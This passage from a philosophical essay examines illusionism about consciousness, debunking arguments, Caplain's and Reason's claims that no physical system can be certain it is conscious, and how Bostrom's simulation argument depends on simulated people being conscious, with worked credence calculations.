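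Frankish (2016) makes this point against acquaintance in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*. To think about her headache, remember it or mention it, Ruth has to represent it mentally, and that process can go wrong. Frankish argues that even if acquaintance is infallible, its certainty could never carry over to what she thinks or says. Joseph Levine thinks acquaintance is the key to understanding consciousness, but he too says, in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019), that it is unclear how our acquaintance with the contents of experience can provide data for a theory of experience.

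So Chalmers's answer works much better if the headache helps to cause the judgement. The pain would then be part of the reason Ruth believes her head hurts, and the comparison with the juror would fail.

### The case for illusionism

Illusionists have a simpler explanation of why consciousness seems to play no part in what we say about it. They think phenomenal consciousness does not exist. Frankish compares it to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone appeared to have this power, we could revise physics to allow for it, look for a known force that would explain it, or work out how the trick is done. Dualists take the first approach to consciousness, most physicalists take the second, and illusionists take the third.

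Frankish explains the illusion roughly as follows. When Ruth has what she calls a headache, her brain is in a complicated state that represents trouble in her head, holds her attention, worsens her mood and makes her want an aspirin. Introspection detects this state but misses its details, and represents the whole of it as one simple quality, the painful feel. Frankish calls the physical property that causes this misrepresentation "quasi-phenomenal" and holds that there is no painful feel in addition to it.

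Daniel Dennett compared this to the icons on a computer screen. Dragging a file into a folder is a useful way to control the computer, but there is no little folder inside the machine. Nicholas Humphrey compared it to the Penrose triangle, a solid figure that could not exist in three-dimensional space. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks like a Penrose triangle from only one angle. For Humphrey, the brain is like Gregory's object, and introspection is the one angle from which the brain seems to have impossible properties.

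Frankish has two main arguments that do not assume consciousness would have to be non-physical. One is that when something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one perspective, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion. The other is that we have no independent way to check introspection. Ruth can take a stick out of water to check whether it is bent, but she can examine her headache only through introspection. Frankish thinks that if introspection could be wrong about whether there are feels at all, the oddness of feels is a good reason to conclude that it is wrong.

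Philip Goff disputes that experience is odd in this way. He holds that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, so experience could be part of matter's inner nature. This weakens the argument from oddness, but only for people who accept that matter has an inner nature that no experiment could detect.

Frankish accepts that, in the technical sense, we are zombies, but he denies Chalmers's claim that it is "all dark inside" a zombie. He thinks having an inner life consists in representing one's own states to oneself, which zombies do as well as we do. Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary of his view, describes consciousness as real but not what it seems. The consciousness he accepts as real is not phenomenal consciousness, which he still regards as an illusion.

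Many people hold the weaker view that experience exists but we are wrong about some of its features. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain's models of itself are never fully accurate, so any workable theory of consciousness almost certainly needs some element of illusion. He may well be right, but Ruth's headache would still hurt even if she were wrong about whether it is simple, private or non-physical. Only the strong view, that there are no phenomenal feels, threatens her certainty that she is having an experience.

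Defenders of the strong view have to explain why it is so hard to believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal in length. The lines still look unequal after we measure them, but nobody finds it hard to accept that they are equal. By contrast, most people can hardly make sense of the idea that their pains do not hurt. François Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this resistance the illusion meta-problem.

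His own proposal is, roughly, that introspection relies on a built-in theory of the mind, according to which being under an illusion means having an experience that does not match the world. On that theory, imagining an illusion of experience requires imagining an experience, so such an illusion seems impossible. This would explain why people react so much more strongly to illusionism than to the news about the two lines. But the explanation is speculative, and people would resist illusionism just as naturally if it were false.

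### The meta-problem and the debunking argument

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with experience. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) used the term "meta-problem" for the problem of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. People say, for example, that no account of the brain could explain the feeling of pain, or that someone else might see red where they see green. Saying such things is behaviour, so it should have an explanation in terms of brain mechanisms, even if experience does not.

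In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers had already imagined a robot that can report what its cameras detect but has no access to the workings of its own circuits. It spots a red tricycle, and we ask how it knows that the tricycle is red. Designing it to answer with a list of active sensors would be inefficient, so it would more likely say that the tricycle just looks red. If it could also reflect on its own states, it might wonder why red looks that way and how mere circuits could explain it. The story doesn't assume that the robot feels anything.

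Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* describes a more recent proposal by Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson. They treat the brain as a machine that makes several layers of inferences about the causes of its sensory signals. Such a machine may come to represent some conclusions in its middle layers as especially certain. A brain could then be sure that it was in pain but puzzled about how that fits with everything else it had inferred.

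If some explanation of this kind is correct, it provides the first premise of a debunking argument:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Atheists use similar arguments when they explain belief in gods by fear and tradition. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers had already argued that the cases are different. People introduced gods to explain other things, such as the apparent design of living things, so a better explanation of those things removes that reason to believe in gods. But people didn't introduce headaches to explain why they hold their heads, so Ruth's pain still needs explaining after we have explained everything she says about it. This is a good reply if Ruth has first-person evidence of pain, but the debunking argument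 is meant to challenge whether she does.

A better reply, which does not depend on first-person evidence, is that "independent" is ambiguous. A physicist could explain Ruth's belief that a table is in front of her by describing particles and light, without mentioning tables. Her belief is still justified, because those particles make up the table, and the table causes her belief. So an explanation does not support the second premise just by leaving out the word "consciousness". The premise is plausible only if consciousness neither causes the processes in the explanation nor is made up of them, and a solution to the meta-problem would not show that.

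The debunking argument is therefore much stronger against some theories than others. Many physicalists think Ruth's headache is the brain state that makes her complain. If so, her headache causes her complaint, and the argument fails. Chalmers himself now finds most promising the view that experience does the causing in the processes that physics and neuroscience describe from the outside. On that view, Ruth's beliefs would also depend on her experience.

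Epiphenomenalists, who hold that experience has no effects, face a harder problem. Even if acquaintance justifies Ruth's belief, it seems an enormous coincidence that a brain which would have said "my head hurts" anyway belongs to someone whose head hurts. They can appeal to laws of nature that link brain states to experiences, but then it is lucky that we have those laws rather than laws under which people feel delighted as they scream and pull their hands from the fire. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that, on such a view, Chalmers's papers are right "by a separate and additional miracle".

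Chalmers admits that even his preferred view does not entirely remove the sense of luck. If something other than experience could have played the same causal role, it seems lucky that experience plays it. Hedda Hassel Mørch's theory might remove the luck, because a strong version of it holds that only pain could play pain's causal role.

Ruth should be more confident that her head hurts than that her headache has no effects, since the second claim rests on a long philosophical argument. So if the two claims can't both be true, she has good reason to give up epiphenomenalism and keep believing that her head hurts. An illusionist will object that this assumes she has a headache in the relevant sense. It does, but the debunking argument gave her reason to doubt that she has one only by assuming that it would have no effects.

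Even a solution to the meta-problem may not settle the dispute. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main views about the hard problem can explain why people report one. Deciding which explanation is correct for a given person requires assuming one of those views. If a neuroscientist traced Ruth's puzzlement to a particular circuit, an illusionist would say that the circuit produces the illusion of pain, and a conventional physicalist would say that it detects the pain.

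Illusionists may also have a debunking problem. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia accepts that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion but rejects physicalism. He argues that combining illusionism with physicalism removes any rational basis for our judgements about consciousness and undermines the evidence that led us to a physical picture of the world. The second charge seems too strong. Scientists need reliable observations, and a physicalist can say that an observation is reliable because of how instruments and brains respond to the world, whether or not it has a phenomenal feel.

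### Whether a seeming is already an experience

Many philosophers think illusionism refutes itself. If it seems to Ruth that her head hurts, they say, then she is having an experience of it hurting. John Searle wrote that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Galen Strawson argues that an illusion of pain would itself be a case of pain. He has likened the denial of consciousness to the theory that the Earth is flat and, according to IAI's *The demystification of consciousness*, called it "the silliest claim ever made".

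The objection works only if "seem" refers to how something feels, as it must in Descartes's argument. Illusionists mean only that Ruth represents or judges that her head hurts. A judgement need not have the properties it represents, so judging that she is in pain need not itself hurt. Frankish therefore rejects the charge of incoherence. He adds that introspection must not itself involve any phenomenal feel, or the illusion would contain what it was supposed to explain.

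Chalmers agrees that illusionism is coherent, although he emphasised the two senses of "seem" when criticising Dennett. He points to the common belief that we see in detail right to the edge of the visual field. People who believe this are wrong about their experience, and they can be wrong without having an extra, detailed experience. An illusionist extends this account to all experience.

Instead of accusing illusionists of incoherence, Chalmers argues that they are wrong about an obvious fact:

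1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Chalmers modelled this argument on Moore, who held up his hands to prove that there is an external world. Illusionists could try to reject the second premise by saying that people feel pain in a functional sense. Chalmers thinks they should be bolder and reject the first, because the obvious sense in which pain hurts is not the functional one.

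Illusionists reply that their theory predicts people will find the first premise obvious. Chalmers accepts the prediction, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds this obvious. Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that defenders of this argument cannot maintain that its crucial premise has the kind of support it needs. Frankish concedes in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to critics, that we have a powerful intuition that phenomenal consciousness is real. But he thinks the rational policy, while neuroscience is still so rudimentary, is to distrust the intuition and see how far illusionist research can get.

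That advice would be sensible if Ruth had only an intuition. We rightly distrust strong hunches about physics, and a hunch about one's own mind could be wrong too. But when her head hurts, she does not seem to infer the pain from the strength of her belief. The pain seems to come before the belief, and she would usually be glad to learn that she was wrong. Chalmers concedes that the illusionist's side is more interesting and that his own can sound like foot-stamping. He still thinks his side is right, though he says neither side has given a truly satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity.

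Illusionists have a coherent account of how Ruth could be convinced that her headache hurts even if it didn't, but they have not shown that it doesn't hurt. Their account would be well supported if her conviction were the only evidence. So she should not argue from how certain she feels, because zombie Ruth could make the same argument. If her reason is the pain itself, it does not matter that zombie Ruth would say the same thing.

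## The argument that no physical system can be certain it is conscious

Ruth's headache can be her reason for believing that she is conscious only if something leads her from the headache to the belief. If she is purely physical, that is presumably a brain process, and brain processes can go wrong. In a small body of work, researchers have tried to turn this worry into a proof that no physical system can be certain it is conscious. Gilbert Caplain published an outline in 1995 that covered only computers, and Catherine Reason, an independent researcher, has since extended it to brains. If the proof works, nothing purely physical can certify its own consciousness, so its consciousness is unprovable in the internal sense.

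### Caplain's two principles

Caplain's paper appeared in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special journal issue whose contributors were mostly critical of strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. His argument sets two principles against each other:

- Reflexivity: conscious beings can know with certainty that they are conscious.
- Cognitive separation: a symbol stored in a machine is separate from whatever it represents.

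A memory cell that stores "door open" is separate from the door, so nobody can tell whether the door is open just by reading the cell. Likewise, nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious just by reading a cell that stores "conscious". A conscious machine would need a record that guaranteed its own truth, and cognitive separation implies that no machine has one.

Bojadžiev (2000), in *Is Consciousness not a Computational Property?*, sets out the details. Let Σ be everything of which the machine is certain, and let T be the statement that everything in Σ is true. Caplain supposed that a conscious machine would be certain of T as well:

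T ∈ Σ

Caplain then argued that the presence of T in Σ must alone be enough to guarantee T to the machine, because any other way of checking T would already rely on T. But by cognitive separation, recording a statement is never enough to guarantee it. He concluded that no machine is conscious.

Bojadžiev objected that ruling out one kind of guarantee does not show that another kind works. The machine may have no guarantee of T. Caplain himself thought that people know some basic truths, such as their own existence, without a clear idea of how they came to know them, and a machine could be in the same position. The argument also does not rely on any special feature of machines, such as a fixed number of internal states, so it should apply to anything that records information, including people. Caplain avoided this result only by restricting cognitive separation to machines.

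This last objection is very hard to answer, because the argument was supposed to establish whether people differ from machines in this respect. Caplain replied in the same volume and, according to Reason, acknowledged that his argument was only an outline and that some of its ideas needed more work.

### Reason's regress

In her 2016 paper, Reason took Caplain to have shown a subtler point than he claimed, that a computer might be conscious but could not use computation to become certain that it was. She then rebuilt the argument without relying on words like "knowledge" and "belief".

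Suppose that a machine M asks itself whether it is conscious. Let E stand for the presence of experience and X for M's answer:

- E = 1 if M is having an experience, and E = 0 if it is not.
- X = YES if E = 1, and X = NO if E = 0 or if M cannot tell.

Some process P in M produces the answer:

X = P(E)

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A process can be faulty. A faulty process, BadP, might answer YES when there is no experience, so that BadP(0) = YES.
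2. So M cannot rely on its answer until it has checked that the process behind it is accurate.
3. Checking P takes a further process, P', which gives the answer X' = P'(P). But P' might be faulty too.
4. So M needs another process, P'', to check P', and so on without end.
5. So M can never determine that its answer is certainly correct.

Having P check itself doesn't help, because a process that answers one question correctly may answer another incorrectly.

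Up to this point, M might still feel certain because it had never thought about the problem. Reason therefore assumes that M can reason as well as a human being, and that no built-in bias stops it from following a valid argument. M can then work through the five steps and conclude that it is not certain. It doesn't have to be certain of the argument, because a good reason for doubt is enough to remove certainty.

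The five steps don't depend on P being a computation, so the argument applies equally to a process in a brain. But Reason says that human beings can be absolutely certain that they are conscious. If every human mental process supervened on a physical one, so that people could not differ mentally without differing physically, people would be in the same position as M. She concludes that some human mental processes do not supervene on physical ones.

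### A prediction about energy

Ruth's brain is still a physical system, so on this argument it cannot be certain of anything, even if she can. If she considers the regress and still says aloud that she is certainly conscious, Reason thinks that either Ruth's mind has become disconnected from her brain, or it has made her brain do something that physics alone would not. She infers that human brains violate the conservation of energy, and names the violation χ, after a Greek word for a gap.

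Reason (2017), in *A Theoretical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem*, suggested how to look for χ. An experimenter would estimate the energy produced in a region of the brain, for example from its uptake of glucose, and the energy consumed there, for example from the magnetic fields of active neurons. Any remaining difference would be the effect:

χ = f(energy produced) − g(energy consumed)

She reported no measurements and asked for collaborators. One obstacle is that existing brain imaging relies on the assumption of conservation and treats both quantities as measures of the same neural activity. Local violations might also cancel out across the whole brain.

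In 2016 Reason also considered whether quantum mechanics could hide the effect. On one interpretation, a brain's exact state is not fixed until somebody has a determinate experience of it. Our experiences might then select brains with cells whose only function is to produce the answer "yes" to "Am I conscious?" She noted that an extraterrestrial visitor would find such brains extremely peculiar.

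The step from the regress to χ is weak. If Ruth's mind changed what her brain did, physics would be incomplete, but energy could still be conserved. For example, a push at right angles to a particle's path changes the particle's direction without changing its energy. The prediction also gives physicalists a reason to re-examine the premises, because conservation of energy is among the best-tested principles in physics and the claim that people are absolutely certain of anything is much more controversial.

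### The later versions

In *A No-Go Theorem for the Mind–Body Problem*, Reason (2019) admitted that her earlier paper had not justified treating mental processes as functions from questions to answers. She also accepted that many philosophers and cognitive scientists deny that people have the certainty she attributes to them. So she separated the theorem, which is about physical systems, from the claim about human beings.

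The theorem now covers every question with a yes-or-no answer. For any process P that answers such a question correctly, there could be a process R that always gives the opposite answer, and M cannot tell from the answer alone which of them produced it. Reason adds an Axiom of Fallibility, which says that nobody can be certain what a physical process will do without ascertaining something about it. She compares this to taking a pebble from a bag of differently coloured pebbles, where the only way to learn its colour is to examine it. Two claims then generate the regress:

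- A physical system can evaluate evidence only by means of a physical process.
- It can establish that a physical process is accurate only by evaluating evidence.

She argues that even an infinite list of checking processes would not be enough, because M could still ask whether all of them were faulty, and none of them answers that question.

She also applied the theorem to Descartes. If M is asking whether it exists, then it exists. But M has to establish that it is asking, which takes another process, so M cannot be certain even of its own existence. She says that if we were physical systems, we could never be certain that we were not dead, in the sense of not existing.

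Closer to Truth's *Reason's No-Go Theorem against Materialism/Supervenience* summarises a 2021 paper by Reason and K. Shah, which replaces the endless series with a circle. A system that observes its own state performs a function that Reason and Shah call ω. To rely on ω, it must also perform a function ξ, which certifies that the processes involved are physically real. But checking ξ means applying ξ to itself, so the system would need the result before it could obtain it. Reason and Shah conclude that no device could record a physical system with humanlike reasoning asserting "I am self-certain". The result concerns what a sound reasoner would be willing to say, so a recording of a talking doll saying those words would not contradict it, because the doll does not reason.

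Reason (2023), in *A Formalizable Proof of the No-Supervenience Theorem*, restated the argument in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. She borrowed the idea of an inference device from David Wolpert, who had shown that all physical systems capable of observation, prediction and memory share a mathematical structure. In her simplified version, an observer that is working correctly enters a state W(p) only when the claim p is true, much as a good smoke alarm sounds only when there is smoke. The state is reliable if the observer could not possibly be in it when p was false:

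□(W(p) → p)

Reason argues that nobody can prove this about a physical process by logic alone. She infers that the observer could be in the state when p is false:

◊(W(p) ∧ ¬p)

M can prove this second formula about itself, and it contradicts the first. She concludes that no physicalist theory can consistently describe something that reasons logically and can accurately determine that it is not in a dreamless sleep. This conclusion is about theories and not directly about brains.

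The doubtful step is from "logic alone cannot prove it" to "it could be false". Physicalists who hold that pains are necessarily identical with brain states can accept Reason's logic but reject this step, because they think these identities could not be false even though logic alone cannot prove them. In a footnote, Reason treats necessities of this kind, which Kripke made famous, as an optional extra axiom. These physicalists would answer that whether something could be false does not depend on the axioms a reasoner starts with.

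### Being certain and certifying it

Published criticism of Reason's versions is scarce. Bojadžiev was answering Caplain. Most of the objections in print appear in Reason's own papers, where she reports what philosophers wrote to her privately. She says many of them are deeply reluctant to accept the result.

Chalmers made what seems to be the most important objection. He suggested that to be certain of something, a person needs only to be certain of that thing, not of an infinite series of further claims about how she arrived at it. Ruth is certain that her head hurts if her grounds leave no room for error. To certify her certainty, she must also establish that they leave none. The regress shows that she can never finish certifying it, but she may be certain even if she never begins to.

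Reason's definitions blur this distinction between being certain and certifying. She calls M certain of a claim if M can determine that the claim is certainly true, which already sounds like certifying. But she later argued for treating the two together. M knows that it relies on some process and that the process may be fallible. If it is, M's answer may be wrong, so M has to rule this out before it can be certain.

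The word "may" is ambiguous. Processes of this general kind can fail, but M loses its certainty only if, given all its evidence, this process may be failing now. If the headache is itself part of Ruth's evidence, as Chalmers holds, she is not in that position. Chalmers put a similar point to Reason, who replied that evaluating any evidence takes another process, which might also fail. That is true, but it is a problem only if Ruth must evaluate her evidence before it can make her certain, and Chalmers's first objection was that she need not.

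Her own comparison with the pebble supports him. We find out a pebble's colour by looking at it, and we don't have to check our eyesight first. But looking does not give us absolute certainty, because we can misperceive the colour. The regress is therefore a serious problem for anyone who agrees with Armstrong that Ruth detects her headache much as she would detect a pebble, but who also wants absolute certainty. Armstrong did not claim such certainty.

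### When the answer contains the experience

A physicalist who wants to keep absolute certainty can deny that any process comes between the headache and the belief. On Chalmers's account of phenomenal belief, the headache is part of the belief. If M's answer X similarly contained the experience E, no faulty process could produce that answer without the experience. Philosophers call this kind of view constitutivism.

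In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Reason considers the simplest case, in which E and X are identical. She grants that X could then be YES only if E were 1. But M could use this, she says, only if it were certain that E and X were identical. It would need a physical process to find that out, and the regress would start again.

The footnote shows that M could not certify the identity, but M might be certain of its experience without certifying it. Bojadžiev gives the example of someone who says "I can speak" and, by saying it, proves that she can. She doesn't need a theory of why some statements prove themselves. Similarly, Ruth's belief could contain her headache even if she had never heard of constitutivism.

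However, a belief that cannot be false is not always certain. Someone who believes a theorem on a hunch cannot be wrong, but they lack good grounds for the belief. Ruth also needs good grounds for believing that she has a headache. She has them if she is acquainted with the headache, so the physicalist has to explain how a brain could be acquainted with its own states. Reason argues that acquaintance is either impossible in a physical system or unable to affect what the system does. But she bases this on the regress, which works only if certainty has to come from checking.

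The footnote is more effective against what Ruth says, because her headache is not part of the word "yes". Reason's worry here matches Frankish's point that the certainty of acquaintance could not carry over to speech.

### How much the argument would prove

Reason says that the word "physical" is redundant in her argument, because the regress arises for any process whose output determines the answer. If Ruth had a soul that worked out whether it was conscious, the soul would have to check its own workings too. So giving up physicalism does not by itself restore Ruth's certainty.

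Reason tries to exempt the non-physical mind by appealing to objectivity. A physical process has properties that do not depend on how things seem to anyone, so there is an objective fact about whether it is accurate, and M has to find it out. She says the process behind human certainty must be real only subjectively, so there is no such fact to find out.

This does not seem to help. Whether Ruth is having an experience does not depend on what answer she gives, so even a purely subjective process could give the wrong one. Reason could reply that no error is possible because the process is the experience, but this is the constitutivist's answer, and Reason required the physicalist to prove it before using it.

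In 2019 Reason stressed that the argument concerned only absolute certainty, and that physical systems might still be *reasonably* certain of being conscious. The 2023 paper extends the result to probabilities. Reason now lets the claim in question be "p has a probability of at least k", where k is any number from 0 to 1, and concludes that M cannot establish any empirical claim with any quantifiable degree of confidence unless it makes further assumptions that are incompatible with physicalism.

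If that were right, a physical system could never establish even that it was probably raining. Yet a weather station can log its forecasts and count how often they come true. Its instruments might be faulty, which is a reason for caution but does not show that the count is worthless. The extension would also undermine the search for χ. An experimenter would have to trust physical scanners, and her own eyes and brain to read them. If nobody can put any confidence in a physical process without certifying it first, she could have no confidence in the measurement.

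Reason makes an exception for logic. She lets M rely on its ability to use modal logic without checking it, because otherwise every claim would be undecidable for M. But M's reasoning also depends on physical processes, and a fault could make an invalid step look valid. If M may trust its reasoning without checking it, she needs to explain why M may not also trust its awareness of a headache. She can reply that truths of logic are necessary and that headaches are not. But this is a difference in what M is thinking about, and the regress concerned how well M's processes work.

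### Giving up certainty instead

Even if the theorem were sound, it would only show that three claims cannot all be true: that people are physical systems, that they can reason soundly, and that they can be absolutely certain of being conscious. Reason rejects the first. A physicalist could instead reject the third and say that Ruth knows, on extremely strong grounds, that she is conscious, without being absolutely certain of it.

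Reason thinks this is too much to accept, because by the same reasoning Ruth could not be certain that she exists. But that consequence is less serious than it sounds, because it means only that Ruth has not completed an endless series of checks on her belief that she exists. It gives her no reason to suspect that she doesn't. On one reading, Descartes too thought that "I exist" fell short of perfect knowledge until he had shown that his mind was reliable.

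It is also doubtful that people have the certainty that the theorem rules out for machines. Reason represents this certainty as a single function that covers an infinite series of checks, and says a physical system would need infinite time or space to perform them all. But when Ruth's head hurts, she does not seem to perform even the first check. If certainty requires these checks, she probably lacks it, whether or not she is purely physical. If it doesn't, she may well be certain, but then the infinite series is no reason to think that a brain could not be certain too.

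Reason, in *The 'No-Supervenience' Theorem and its Implications for Theories of Consciousness*, applies the theorem to four theories and says it rules out the current form of one of them, Frankish's illusionism. Illusionists already doubt what introspection tells us, so it seems they can easily reply that people are not absolutely certain they are conscious. Reason had tried to block this reply by noting that her proof works just as well for the claim "It is absolutely certain that I have at least the illusion of being conscious". But an illusionist can also deny that people are absolutely certain of that.

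According to Closer to Truth, Reason now says that whether to accept Descartes's argument as a basis for certainty is "a purely empirical question", which theory alone cannot decide. But an experiment that asked Ruth whether she was absolutely certain of being conscious would not distinguish her from a machine running BadP, because both would say yes.

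## How the simulation argument depends on consciousness

The simulation argument requires that simulated people can be conscious, because Bostrom counts only people with experiences like ours. It does not require anyone to be certain of being conscious.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, imagines a "posthuman" civilisation, one with most of the technology we can already show to be physically possible. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, which reproduce the entire mental history of its ancestors. The programmers could leave out the inside of the Earth and compute what an electron microscope shows only when somebody looks through one, so they would not have to simulate every atom. If a simulated scientist noticed a mistake, the programmers could edit her brain or rewind a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

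Most of the computation would go into simulating brains. Bostrom estimates that one brain needs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that all the people who have ever lived would need 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (His figures of 100 billion people living 50 years each give a total roughly ten times higher.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so even on the higher figures it would finish an ancestor-simulation in well under a thousandth of a second.

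If simulations are that cheap, Bostrom argues, at least one of these three claims must be true:

- Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. The other symbols are:

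- f_P, the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman
- f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and able to do so
- N, the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs
- f_sim, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations

For each civilisation there are, on average, H unsimulated people and f_P f_I N simulations, with H people in each simulation. So:

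f_sim = f_P f_I N H / (f_P f_I N H + H)

H cancels, which leaves:

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, that one posthuman civilisation in ten runs ancestor-simulations, and that each of those runs 10,000. Then f_P f_I N is 100, so there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99 percent. Bostrom expects N to be far larger than 10,000. If N were a trillion, unsimulated people would outnumber simulated ones only if fewer than one civilisation in a trillion ever ran ancestor-simulations.

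Someone can accept this argument and still think we are not simulated, because one of the first two claims may be true instead. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number. He reports that people who hear the argument often find it obvious which of the three claims is true, but disagree about which one.

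### From a fraction to a credence

Even if 99 percent of people are simulated, it takes a further step to conclude that Ruth should be 99 percent confident that she is. Bostrom relies here on what he calls a bland indifference principle. Writing Cr for credence, or degree of belief:

Cr(I am simulated, given f_sim = x) = x

Bostrom defends the principle with an example about genes. Suppose that 60 percent of people carry a certain sequence in their junk DNA, and that it has no effect anyone could notice without a laboratory test. Ruth has not taken the test, so she should be 60 percent confident that she carries the sequence. This holds even though the carriers all have different lives and experiences, as long as she knows of nothing in her own experience that bears on the question. Bostrom adds that if almost everyone were simulated and everyone bet in line with the principle, almost everyone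 would win.

The principle applies only to Ruth's uncertainty about which person she is. It does not require her to divide her confidence equally between rival theories about the world, such as theories about whether civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

The indifference principle is nevertheless controversial. In one of Adam Elga's thought experiments, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that his enemies have made ten exact duplicates of him, and that any duplicate who tries to destroy it will suffer for it. By the indifference principle, he is ten times as likely to be a duplicate as the original, so he should not try. Many philosophers think that the original still has reason to believe he is the original. Adlam's doubts about pure self-location, in which someone lacks no ordinary fact about the world but doesn't know which person in it they are, also apply to exact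 duplicates. They apply less clearly to Bostrom's case, in which people have different experiences, because Ruth could then find herself in a complete description of the world and learn whether she was simulated. Her ignorance is much more like ignorance of her genes, because in both cases she lacks an ordinary fact about herself.

Others object that Ruth has evidence that no sim could have. If she is looking at a wooden desk, the desk itself is part of her evidence, and a sim with the same experience has no wooden desk in front of it. Chalmers answers this with an analogy in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his 2022 book on virtual worlds. If Ruth knows that nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms that look exactly like zebras, she should be 90 percent confident that the one she is looking at is a hologram, even if it is real. This seems right, because her knowledge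 about zoos defeats whatever evidence the real zebra gives her.

### Sim blockers

Chalmers accepts the general argument but finds several faults in Bostrom's formula. The minor ones change the numbers by only a few orders of magnitude. For example, people in the distant past probably did not have experiences much like ours, and a simulation might cover one town rather than all of history. A more serious fault is that the formula leaves out unsimulated beings with human-type experiences. Posthumans might create large numbers of them, for example by re-enacting history with living people on other planets or by building conscious robots, and these beings could outnumber the sims.

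The step from the fraction to the conclusion also contains a logical error. Suppose Ruth knows that either civilisations die out early or most people are sims, but has no idea which. She should be very confident that either civilisations die out early or she is a sim, but only about 50 percent confident that she is a sim. This holds even if most people are in fact sims, because she doesn't know that they are.

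Chalmers therefore states the conclusion differently. A sim blocker is anything that would prevent most humanlike beings from being sims, and we should be highly confident that either there is a sim blocker or we are sims. His list includes:

- Intelligent sims are impossible.
- Conscious sims are impossible.
- Sims take too much computer power.
- Unsimulated civilisations die out before they create sims.
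- Unsimulated civilisations choose not to create sims.
- Simulators avoid creating conscious sims, for instance on ethical grounds.

Bostrom's first two alternatives correspond to civilisations dying out before they can run simulations of people and choosing not to run them. He assumes that simulated people can be conscious, instead of listing the possibility that they can't as another alternative. In his appendices, Chalmers calls this division between assumptions and alternatives fairly arbitrary. It also makes the argument look less dependent on the philosophy of mind than it is. A reader who thinks that civilisations usually survive and that posthumans would want to run simulations seems to be left with only the third alternative, but she could also deny that simulated people are conscious.

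### Counting only conscious sims

Bostrom takes substrate independence "as a given", but he needs only a modest version of it: that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. His argument does not require this to be a necessary truth, or that a computer would be conscious just because it behaved like a person.

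But Bostrom does need that much, because f_sim is the fraction of people with experiences who are simulated. He also describes simulated people who might have no experiences. A simulation might include only one person or a small group in full and surround them with "shadow-people", simulated in enough detail to avoid arousing suspicion. Bostrom suggests in his FAQ that programmers could produce such extras from stored statistical patterns, without any conscious experience. If Ruth is conscious, she could not be one of these extras, however many there were.

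We can make the dependence explicit by adding a factor c, the share of sims that are conscious:

f_sim = c f_P f_I N / (c f_P f_I N + 1)

What follows is a worked illustration, not an estimate. Keep f_P and f_I at 0.1 and N at 10,000, and assume that every unsimulated person is conscious. Then:

- If c = 1, there are 100 conscious sims for each unsimulated person, and f_sim is 100/101.
- If c = 0.01, there is one conscious sim for each unsimulated person, and f_sim is one half.
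- If c = 0, there are no conscious sims, and f_sim is zero.

When N is very large, a low value of c makes little difference unless it is extremely close to zero. If N is 10 billion and 1 percent of sims are conscious, conscious sims would still outnumber unsimulated people by a million to one. But if no computer program can have experiences, then c is exactly zero, and there are no conscious sims however large N is.

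Ruth doesn't know the value of c. Suppose she is 50 percent confident that all sims are conscious and 50 percent confident that none are. There are two ways to work out how confident she should be that she is a sim, and they give very different answers.

She could take the fraction of sims in each case and average the two:

0.5 × 100/101 + 0.5 × 0 = 50/101, or about 0.495

Or she could first weight each case by how many conscious people it contains. For each unsimulated person there are 101 conscious people in total if sims are conscious, and just one if they aren't:

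(0.5 × 100) / (0.5 × 101 + 0.5 × 1) = 50/51, or about 0.98

The rules differ over whether Ruth's existence is evidence that sims are conscious. If she averages, she stays 50 percent confident that they are and applies the indifference principle separately within each case. If she weights by observers, she treats her existence as a reason to favour the case with more people. This raises her confidence that sims are conscious from 50 percent to 101/102, or about 99 percent, before she considers which of those people she is.

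Defenders of the weighting rule, known as the self-indication assumption, can say that a world with more people gave Ruth more chances to exist. But the rule oddly makes Ruth almost certain that computers can be conscious without her learning anything about brains or computers, and the more simulations she imagines posthumans running, the more certain she becomes. Bostrom's indifference principle does not support this, since it doesn't cover how to choose between theories. Chalmers's appendices use simple averaging, which seems the safer rule. Under that rule, Ruth's confidence that she is a sim of this kind can never exceed her confidence that such sims can be conscious.

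Simulated people could be pure sims, whose brains are part of the simulation, or biosims, whose biological brains are outside the simulation but wired into it, like those of the people in *The Matrix*. Biosims would be conscious even if no computer could be. But somebody would have to keep each biosim's brain alive, so making them in large numbers would take a lot of resources. The statistical argument is therefore mainly about pure sims, and depends on whether software can be conscious.

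### Replacing neurons one at a time

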